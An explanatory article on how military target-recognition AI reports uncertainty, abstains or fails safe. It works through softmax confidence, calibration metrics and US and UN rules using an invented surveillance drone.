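# Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behaviour in military AI

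## What does it mean for a military AI system to be unsure?

Automatic target recognition software identifies vehicles, aircraft, ships and other objects in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Much recent research on it uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such a network returns a label for whatever image it receives. The label may be wrong because the image is too blurred to identify the object, because the training examples contained nothing like it, or because there is mud on the lens. Requirements for uncertainty reporting, abstention and fail-safe behaviour specify what the system must do in these cases, such as show a probability, return "unknown", fly home, or give the controls back to a person.

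In the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee advising the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) said that deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. It also warned that a mislabelled object may later inform a targeting decision.

"Unsure" is shorthand here, because a network has no doubts. People use the network's outputs and checks on the equipment to judge how likely the system is to be wrong.

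### The example drone

All worked numbers about recognition are for an invented aircraft, called the example drone. It carries a camera that takes 30 frames a second and a neural network that gives each vehicle one of four labels: tank, air-defence launcher, military truck or civilian vehicle. The network takes 12 milliseconds to process an image once. A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the onboard computer has time for at most two passes per frame.

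A radio link, which can fail, connects the drone to an operator who supervises four such aircraft. Together the four produce 12 detections a minute. The operator needs 20 seconds to review each one, so can review only three of the 12. The requirements must specify what happens to the other nine.

### From an image to a probability

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in any weather, the numbers record the strength of the echo. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products and, in a common design called a ReLU network, replaces every negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on. The last layer produces one score per label, which can be any number, positive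 or negative. Training adjusts the weights, over many labelled images, until the correct label usually gets the highest score.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Here s(i) is the score for label i and K is the number of labels. Suppose the example drone's network scores a vehicle 5 for tank, 2 for launcher, 1 for military truck and 0 for civilian vehicle. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 159.5, so the probabilities are about 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. A system's confidence is the probability it attaches to its own output, here 0.93 for "tank".

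This arithmetic does not guarantee that the system is right 93% of the time when it returns 0.93. That depends on calibration, the agreement between the system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it gives at 0.9 are correct. Statisticians have formal measures of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Calibration is a property of a large set of outputs gathered under particular conditions, so nobody can determine it from a single detection.

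### Why a high score does not show that the object is familiar

The network's probabilities must add up to one across its labels. A towed howitzer fits none of the example drone's four labels, yet at least one of them will receive a probability of at least 0.25, and possibly much higher. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a network trained on cats and dogs has to classify a picture of a cactus as one or the other.

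Softmax also discards information because it uses only the differences between scores. Scores of −1, −4, −5 and −6 produce the same 0.93 for "tank" as the scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 did, so a vehicle that scores low under every label can receive the same confidence as a good match. The exponential also magnifies small gaps between scores, so doubling all four original scores raises confidence from 0.93 to 0.997.

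Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change linearly with the input. Multiplying almost any input by a growing factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit, so confidence approaches 1. They argue that rescaling the softmax or adding a reject option based on it will not catch such inputs.

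The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also tested images. They scaled up random noise until the networks gave it 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Ordinary networks trained on four standard image sets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of these images. The test is artificial, since no camera produces such noise by accident, but it shows that high confidence does not guarantee that an input is familiar.

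In practice, confidence is a better guide than the theorem suggests. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. Taken alone, that number is badly misleading, but real digits tended to score higher still. Given one digit and one noise image at random, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that the same statistic ranged from 75 to 99% across various image sets and network designs, where guessing would give 50%. Their explanation is that a deep network filters for the features that separate its own classes. An unfamiliar (or "out-of-distribution") input usually has few of those features, or has them in odd combinations,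 so its scores are lower and closer together.

The filter stops helping when the unfamiliar object shares the features of a known class. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap was a larger cause of failure than runaway extrapolation. This matters a good deal for military use because an unknown armoured vehicle looks much more like a known one than clothing looks like handwritten digits.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a network on five of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR, a public set of radar images that US defence agencies released in the 1990s, and tested it on all ten. A simple threshold on confidence separated the known vehicles from the unknown ones fairly well. When they trained on the other five types instead, the separation was much worse, although the best threshold hardly changed. An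 army cannot choose which vehicles will be missing from its training data, so a good result on one set of unknown vehicles is weak evidence that the system will recognise a different set as unknown.

### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A model's output can be wrong or hesitant because of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when an image fits more than one label and even a perfect model could not tell which is right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, usually because the training data contained too few examples of the case or none. For a network trained on digits, Pearce and colleagues give a numeral halfway between a 1 and a 7 as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of clothing as an example of epistemic uncertainty.

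A battlefield example of aleatoric uncertainty would be an air-defence launcher built on the same chassis as an ordinary supply truck. Its tubes are lowered under a tarpaulin, and at long range it is only a few pixels wide. The system should split its probability between "launcher" and "military truck", and another ten thousand pictures of the same kind would not change that. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, explains that measuring something new can help. Here, the drone could fly closer or also carry a thermal camera.

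Epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when the enemy fields a new launcher after the developers have finished collecting training images. The picture may be sharp, and a human specialist might identify the vehicle at once, but the network has had no examples to learn from. More training data would resolve this kind of uncertainty.

Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, found both kinds of uncertainty in overhead images of aircraft. The Airbus A330 and the Boeing 787 are almost the same size, with an overlap of 0.945 on a scale where 1 means identical size distributions. More images will not help separate the two by size, though other details of their appearance might. The ARJ21, a regional jet, differs in size from the other types but had the fewest training examples, and the network never ranked it first. Adding ARJ21 examples reduced that problem.

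The ARJ21 results also show a weakness in a common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is to run several variants of a network and measure how much they disagree. Huang and Mayer sampled 16 variants of the final layer. These variants disagreed little on the ARJ21, because the class with too little training data scored below another class in all of them.

A radar study gives a closer parallel to the missing launcher. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on 40 types of civilian vehicle. Thirty types had training images taken at two radar angles, 15° and 60° below the horizontal, and the other ten had images at 15° only. Tested at 60°, the networks named those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other thirty types. Uniform guessing would have assigned 75% to those thirty. Accuracy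 on the thirty types themselves was 68.6%, so the system would have seemed competent to a user at that angle. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the experiment counted which label scored highest and did not report confidence, so it is better evidence of misidentification than of confidence.

Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge depends partly on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance but which becomes a matter of missing knowledge for anyone able to measure the coin's exact motion. Similarly, one camera cannot resolve the uncertainty about the launcher under its tarpaulin, but a system with another sensor could.

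Measuring the two separately is harder still. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites results in which estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimators designed for that purpose, and concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly. The distinction still helps developers decide whether to collect more images or fit another sensor, but it is an unreliable basis for a rule that would require the drone to identify the type of uncertainty in each detection during flight and choose its response accordingly.

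### Degradation and the operating envelope

Degradation is a loss of function in the equipment or its connections. It can accompany either kind of uncertainty but has a different source. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming, alongside speckle noise and objects that block the view, among the disturbances that a radar recogniser should withstand. A film of mud on the example drone's lens after a low pass would be a typical case.

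Mud alters the image, so it may lower the network's confidence, though this isn't guaranteed. Losing the radio link doesn't affect the image, so the network will go on returning 0.93 for "tank" even though the operator can't receive it. Because confidence cannot reveal this kind of failure, the drone needs a monitor, which is a component that watches inputs, outputs or system health and triggers the specified response. For the link, a simple timer that records when the operator's last message arrived would be enough. The National Academies committee, writing about the links that developers use to update models, found that the assumption of constant high-bandwidth connections fails in most Air Force operational settings, especially in a conflict. An operator's link to a drone has to work under the same conditions.

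Every system also has an operating envelope, which is the set of conditions (targets, terrain, weather, sensors, countermeasures) for which its makers specified and tested it. Radar researchers define these conditions explicitly. In the standard MSTAR test, the training images are taken at an angle of 17° and the test images at 15°. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) adds "extended operating conditions", including test angles of 30° and 45°, different versions of the same vehicle, and images with added noise.

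An operating envelope can have unexpected limits. Shaya trained networks on images of vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil. Their accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes but only 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya trained and tested networks with the surroundings blanked out, accuracy on these other scenes rose to 30.8%. The original networks had partly learned to recognise the ground instead of the vehicles, so a requirement that specified the targets but not the terrain would not have covered this failure.

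Some departures from the envelope are easy to detect without using the network. Radar crews know the angle at which they collect each image, so Shaya proposes comparing that angle with those in the training library and passing the image to an analyst if the difference is large.

### What the system can do about it

Engineers call a system's required response to uncertainty or degradation its fallback. The mildest fallback is to continue the task and report the confidence along with the label, which suits ambiguous data. If the confidence scores are well calibrated, an operator who receives "launcher 0.5, military truck 0.5" learns that the two are equally likely and can ask for a closer look.

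The system can also decline to classify. Abstention means giving no label, usually by returning "unknown"; deferral means passing the undecided case to a person. Either can be used when an input is too ambiguous to act on or when the object is unfamiliar, but detecting unfamiliar objects requires an addition to the plain softmax. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, observed that existing target recognisers assume the same classes in use as in training and cope poorly with new ones. One remedy, from *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025), returns "unknown" when an output lies too far from the typical outputs for the known classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability dominates far from the training data. This protects against inputs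 of the kind in Hein's theorem, but less obviously against a new vehicle that closely resembles a known one.

Withholding a label is usually not enough when a system is degraded, because an opaque lens or the loss of a reliable position affects every detection and perhaps the flight itself. A safe state is the condition a system must enter when it cannot continue its task with acceptable risk. For an unarmed version of the example drone, that might mean climbing and flying to a recovery point.

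Handover returns control of an ongoing task from the automation to a person. It fits cases where the equipment still works but the automation is unreliable in the current conditions, as when the drone drifts into a city from the open country where its makers tested it. Unlike deferral, which sends the operator one picture to judge, handover passes on the whole task, so the operator needs time to take over.

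Deferral and handover both depend on the radio link and on an operator who is free to respond. A jammer that cuts the link rules out both, at a time when the enemy is nearby and the drone is likely to encounter unfamiliar vehicles. The drone can then only abstain or enter the safe state, and it has to do so without help.

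## What do current military rules require when a system is unsure or degraded?

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires a fallback when a weapon cannot stay within the limits its commander has set, but not when its recognition software has probably misidentified the target.

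### Limits on time and place

Under the directive, a weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Suppose a commander sends an armed version of the example drone to spend 20 minutes attacking air-defence launchers inside a square five kilometres wide. If the drone is following a launcher that drives out of the square in the 19th minute, the directive requires it to break off or get the operator's approval. But if the network labels an unfamiliar crane truck "launcher" with a confidence of 0.93 in the fifth minute, well inside the square, this requirement does not apply because the drone has not exceeded any limit.

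A commander could narrow the gap by setting limits on visibility or terrain, or even a minimum confidence, since "operational constraints" seems broad enough to include them. But the directive doesn't require this, and a minimum confidence would help only if the network were well calibrated.

The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited only the time an engagement could take. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted it, compares the two versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He concludes from the geographic limit added in 2023 that the Department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The 2012 text also required a weapon to "seek" more operator input before continuing, whereas the 2023 text requires it to "obtain" that input. A drone that sends a request over a jammed link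 has sought input but not obtained it, so under the newer wording it must end the engagement.

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons behaved in this way. Since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. "Confidence" here means how sure the weapon's evaluators are. The directive uses the word several times, but never for the probability that a network assigns to a label.

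The directive's definition of failure comes closer to covering the crane truck problem. It includes any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", and the listed causes include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. According to the definition, this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not removing all risk "by never engaging targets". This is sensible, because a drone that returned "unknown" for every vehicle would never attack the wrong one but would be useless. However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

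Autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive and non-lethal ones, must pass two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, the officials verify that the design can terminate an engagement or obtain operator input. Before fielding, they verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to identify changes in the environment, the data inputs or the use of the weapon that could contribute to failures. This does not require a monitor on board the weapon, because an office that collects reports from units might satisfy it.

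If there is an urgent military need, any of four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still be able to terminate an engagement, but the senior reviewers may not have checked that it can.

### Lost communications

The 2012 directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. If the operator of the armed drone in the example had chosen one launcher before the link failed, the drone could still engage that launcher but could not switch to another.

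The 2023 directive no longer contains this rule, but its conditions for exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review have a similar effect. These weapons are exempt only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need approval as an autonomous weapon. Because this condition covers only intended functions, it does not address a drone that switches targets because of a software fault. The old rule addressed that behaviour specifically, while the new directive covers it only through the general duty to minimise failures.

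The communications link now matters more for some defensive weapons. Both versions of the directive let certain weapons defend bases, ships or vehicles without special approval if an operator supervises them. Scharre points out that the old version required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version drops that condition and extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the operator is far away, that ability depends on the link, and the directive has no specific rule on what the weapon must do when the link fails.

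### What the operator must be able to see

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It must show which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, and give "transparent feedback on system status". The directive does not define system status. A display showing that the camera, the link and the network were all running would arguably comply, even if the network was labelling vehicles that were not in its training data. A programme may also display confidence, but the directive does not require it.

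A separate clause, new in 2023, requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre links it to the difficulty of explaining what deep neural networks do. An official could cite it to demand confidence scores. But "relevant personnel" need not mean the operator, so a developer might try to satisfy the clause with logs that engineers read after the mission.

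None of this applies if the example drone carries no weapons, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A commander could still use the drone's "launcher" label to direct an artillery strike, which is the kind of risk the National Academies committee warned about.

### Test manuals and guidance

Unarmed systems do fall under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect in December 2024. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, such as the drone's network, and leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

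The manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including unfamiliar inputs, which the manual calls "out-of-distribution samples".

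The stated purpose of those samples is to demonstrate robustness, which differs from abstention. If the test set contains tanks in snow and the training data had none, a robust network will still label them "tank". If the test set contains a towed howitzer, which fits none of the example drone's labels, the only correct output is "unknown". The manual does not require testers to check for this output.

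The manual's clearest reference to a fallback concerns systems already in service. Test organisations must support monitoring of these systems, for example through "automated alert or disengage systems" and the ability to return to earlier versions or "safer modes if problematic performance occurs". The manual does not require every system to have a safer mode, and it does not define problematic performance.

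The manual does not require calibration either. The metrics it names for a test strategy are accuracy, precision and recall. For launchers, precision is the share of vehicles labelled "launcher" that really are launchers, and recall is the share of real launchers that receive that label. None of the three metrics uses the confidence score. Suppose two networks give identical labels to 1,000 vehicles and are right about 900, but one always reports a confidence of 0.90 and the other always reports 0.99. They score the same on all three metrics, although the second is badly overconfident. A programme may add a calibration metric, since the test strategy must explain how it will derive further metrics to suit the mission. The manual does list "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system" among the things to evaluate, but "confidence" there means trust.

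The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also addresses trust. It advises government teams that test systems during development, but it is guidance and does not bind programmes as a directive does. It names "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing is critical. The phrase usually means that people rely on a system as much as its performance deserves. Trust can be well calibrated even when the system's own outputs are not, for example when an operator has learned that a network's confidence score of 0.99 usually means about a 0.90 chance of being correct.

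The guidebook also presents a runtime assurance architecture, a kind of design in which a monitor watches a complex component during operation and switches to a simpler, better-understood one when a limit is about to be broken. Such a backup is useful because, according to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly due to outputs that are hard to predict and can change with small changes in the input.

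Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. That principle includes no numerical threshold.

### Changes under way in Washington

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by late November, which would leave the 2023 text in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a rewrite and identifies disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. The definition matters for a drone that loses its link because it determines whether the design needs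 senior review.

Congress may add its own duties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved such rules in its defence bill, which includes duties on human intervention, termination and manual control. Duties in a statute would be harder to drop than those in a directive, which the Department can reissue by itself. They would help most when an operator has a working link to the system and already knows that something is wrong. They would help less when a network gives a wrong label with high confidence, since the operator might see no reason to intervene.

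These provisions were not yet law in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the annual defence act still had to be negotiated and passed, and that its future was uncertain because control of both chambers was about to change. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that work was under way to combine the House and Senate versions.

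### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its December 2025 draft included a clause on deactivation and self-destruction, which are possible safe states for a weapon. In September 2026 the group adopted a text without the earlier references to predictability and reliability.

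Their removal matters because a deactivation mechanism works only after a person or a monitor has detected a problem. A duty of reliability could have given reviewers grounds to demand evidence of how often a weapon misidentifies unfamiliar objects. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements but did not settle their legal nature.

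The treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November, also left the question open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the conference gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the "watered-down agreement" to opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other large arms producers.

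The United States and Russia have argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and it does. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. On this view, a commander who knowingly uses a drone that cannot tell launchers from crane trucks near a building site may already be breaking the law. The United States has also promoted its own standard at the UN. Scharre describes the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centrepiece of the US position there.

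The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the existing rules insufficient. It argues that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the law hard to comply with. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not produced a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding outcome was still possible.

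A ban on unpredictable weapons would address the crane truck case more directly than a limit on time and place does. But states would still have to agree on how much unpredictability is too much and how to measure it.

### The missing threshold

Directive 3000.09 tasks the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering with overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expects this to help answer how safe and reliable a weapon must be before approval. The Under Secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the "non-AI elements" of weapons. For AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that implement the Department's ethical principles, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior".

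A tester can check the example drone's limits on time and place with a clock and a position receiver. To check its response to an unfamiliar vehicle, the tester would need figures for how often it may label a civilian vehicle "launcher" and the confidence level below which it must return "unknown". To check its response to a lost link, the tester would need a maximum time for reaching a safe state. Neither the directive nor Manual 5000.101 gives these figures, so each programme has to choose its own and write them into its requirements.

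## When is a neural network's confidence calibrated?

Suppose a programme requires the example drone to return "unknown" whenever its confidence is below 0.8. The operator wants this to mean that any label the drone returns has at least an 80% chance of being right. That is true only if the network is calibrated, and researchers define calibration in several ways, some much stricter than others.

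### Definitions

The usual definition concerns only the top label, which is the one with the highest probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(top label is correct | confidence = p) = p

The bar means "given that". The probability refers to a particular population of inputs, such as all the vehicles the drone would photograph in one region in summer. A network can be calibrated for that population and badly miscalibrated for another.

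Per-class calibration is stricter. It applies the same condition to every label, whether or not that label came top. For each label k and each value q,

P(true label is k | p(k) = q) = q

where p(k) is the probability that the network gives to label k. The drone's network could satisfy the top-label definition and fail this one. Suppose it reports a confidence of 0.80 for 200 vehicles:

| Label returned | Vehicles | Confidence | Correct | Share correct |
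|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 100 | 0.80 | 95 | 95% |
| Launcher | 100 | 0.80 | 65 | 65% |
| Both | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 80% |

Taken together, the labels are right exactly 80% of the time. But a commander who sends artillery only against launchers would be relying on labels that are right 65% of the time.

The strictest definition requires that, among all inputs given the same list of probabilities, each label is correct as often as its probability indicates. A network can pass the per-class test and still fail this one. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.5 each to launcher and military truck for 100 vehicles, to launcher and civilian vehicle for another 100, and to military truck and civilian vehicle for 100 more. If 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are launchers, then half of the 200 vehicles with a launcher probability of 0.5 are launchers, as the per-class test requires.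 The other two labels can balance in the same way. But when an operator sees "launcher 0.5, military truck 0.5", the vehicle is a launcher 60% of the time.

Checking whole lists of probabilities is rarely practical, because few inputs receive the same four. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) uses the top-label definition for this reason, as do most studies. For a weapon or a targeting aid, a per-class check on the labels that can lead to an attack seems a sensible minimum.

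### Expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so testers group outputs with similar confidence into bins. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of outputs in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the example drone labels 1,000 vehicles in a trial:

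| Confidence bin | Vehicles | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.084, so confidence differs from accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average.

ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so an underconfident network could also have an ECE of 0.084. Averaging also obscures the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, which is 0.10 here and occurs in the top bin, where every output would pass the 0.8 threshold. Errors can also cancel within a bin, as they do for the 200 vehicles in the earlier table, which have an ECE of zero. A per-class version, which *CARD* (2026) applies to medical scans, calculates the gaps separately for each label's probabilities and would detect the problem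 with launchers.

The choice of bins also affects ECE. Minderer and colleagues found that, within one family of networks, whether the more accurate ones looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. A requirement that sets a maximum ECE should therefore specify the bins.

### The Brier score

A network can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't help separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The drone's network labelled 73% of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. If its developers replaced every confidence score with 0.73, the ECE would fall to zero, but any confidence threshold would then accept either every label or none.

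The Brier score penalises this. For one input, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = Σ [p(k) − y(k)]²

where y(k) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Testers average the result over all inputs, and some also divide by the number of labels. The score for one input ranges from 0, for certainty about the correct label, to 2, for certainty about a wrong one. The probabilities in the softmax example (0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006) score about 0.007 if the vehicle really is a tank and 1.78 if it is a launcher.

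A simpler version uses only the confidence and whether the top label was correct. On this version the constant 0.73 scores 0.197. The original network scores 0.180, which is better despite its overconfidence (this assumes that each output has the average confidence of its bin). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a decomposition that explains the difference:

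Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how often each outcome occurs. Resolution measures how well the network separates cases with different chances of being right. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. For the original network, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability is 0.197 − 0.024 + 0.007 = 0.180. The constant has neither miscalibration nor resolution.

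The Brier score reflects both accuracy and calibration, so an improvement could come from either. Ovadia and colleagues also note that the score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. If only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, a network could give poor probabilities for launchers and still score well.

Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, suggest calibration error as one measure for certifying drones and other machines that use AI. In their preliminary work on a system that detects drones, the model was less likely to be correct when its uncertainty was high. This is evidence of resolution, which is easy to mistake for calibration, but a badly overconfident model could show the same pattern.

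### Why training produces overconfidence

Training usually minimises log loss, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.93 gives a loss of 0.07, and a probability of 0.997 gives a loss of 0.003. With unlimited data, the network with the lowest loss would be perfectly calibrated. But with a finite training set, a large network can learn to label nearly every training image correctly. Further training can then still reduce the loss by making the network's scores larger, which pushes its confidence towards 1. The network still makes mistakes on new images, so its confidence there is higher than its accuracy.

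Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probability estimates got worse, as measured by log loss. Calibration also deteriorated when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. They did not claim to have proved that these changes caused the deterioration.

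### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which corrects the confidence after training. Developers freeze the network and run it on labelled images it did not train on. They divide all the scores by a single number, the temperature T, before applying softmax, and find the T that gives the lowest log loss on those images. The system then uses that T for every input.

With a temperature of 2, the drone's scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and its confidence in "tank" falls from 0.93 to 0.69. A temperature below 1 would raise that confidence. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of another 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and it usually worked better than more elaborate corrections.

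Temperature scaling cannot correct every calibration error. In the table of 200 vehicles, the network was too cautious about tanks and too confident about launchers, but a single temperature would raise its confidence about both or lower it about both.

### Newer networks

Later work showed that more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest were both accurate and well calibrated, notably vision transformers, which do not use the small sliding filters (convolutions) of earlier networks.

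*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in still newer designs. On ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories, a network called ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision transformer.

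Underconfidence is also a problem, because an underconfident drone would return "unknown" for many vehicles that it had labelled correctly, and its operator can review only three of every 12 detections.

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on its type. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw probabilities from CLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with text, are nearly uniform. Ordinary classifiers tend to be somewhat overconfident when conditions change.

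### What happens when conditions change

In an early large-scale comparison, Ovadia and colleagues distorted ImageNet's test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, and ran a standard 50-layer network on the resulting 80 test sets. The median ECE was 0.102 for the plain network and 0.072 after temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images. On a quarter of the sets, the temperature-scaled network's ECE was 0.129 or higher. Guo and colleagues had measured about 0.02 for similar networks on undistorted ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling. An ensemble of ten separately trained networks, whose predictions were averaged, did best, with a median of 0.032. In a separate test on advertising clicks, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

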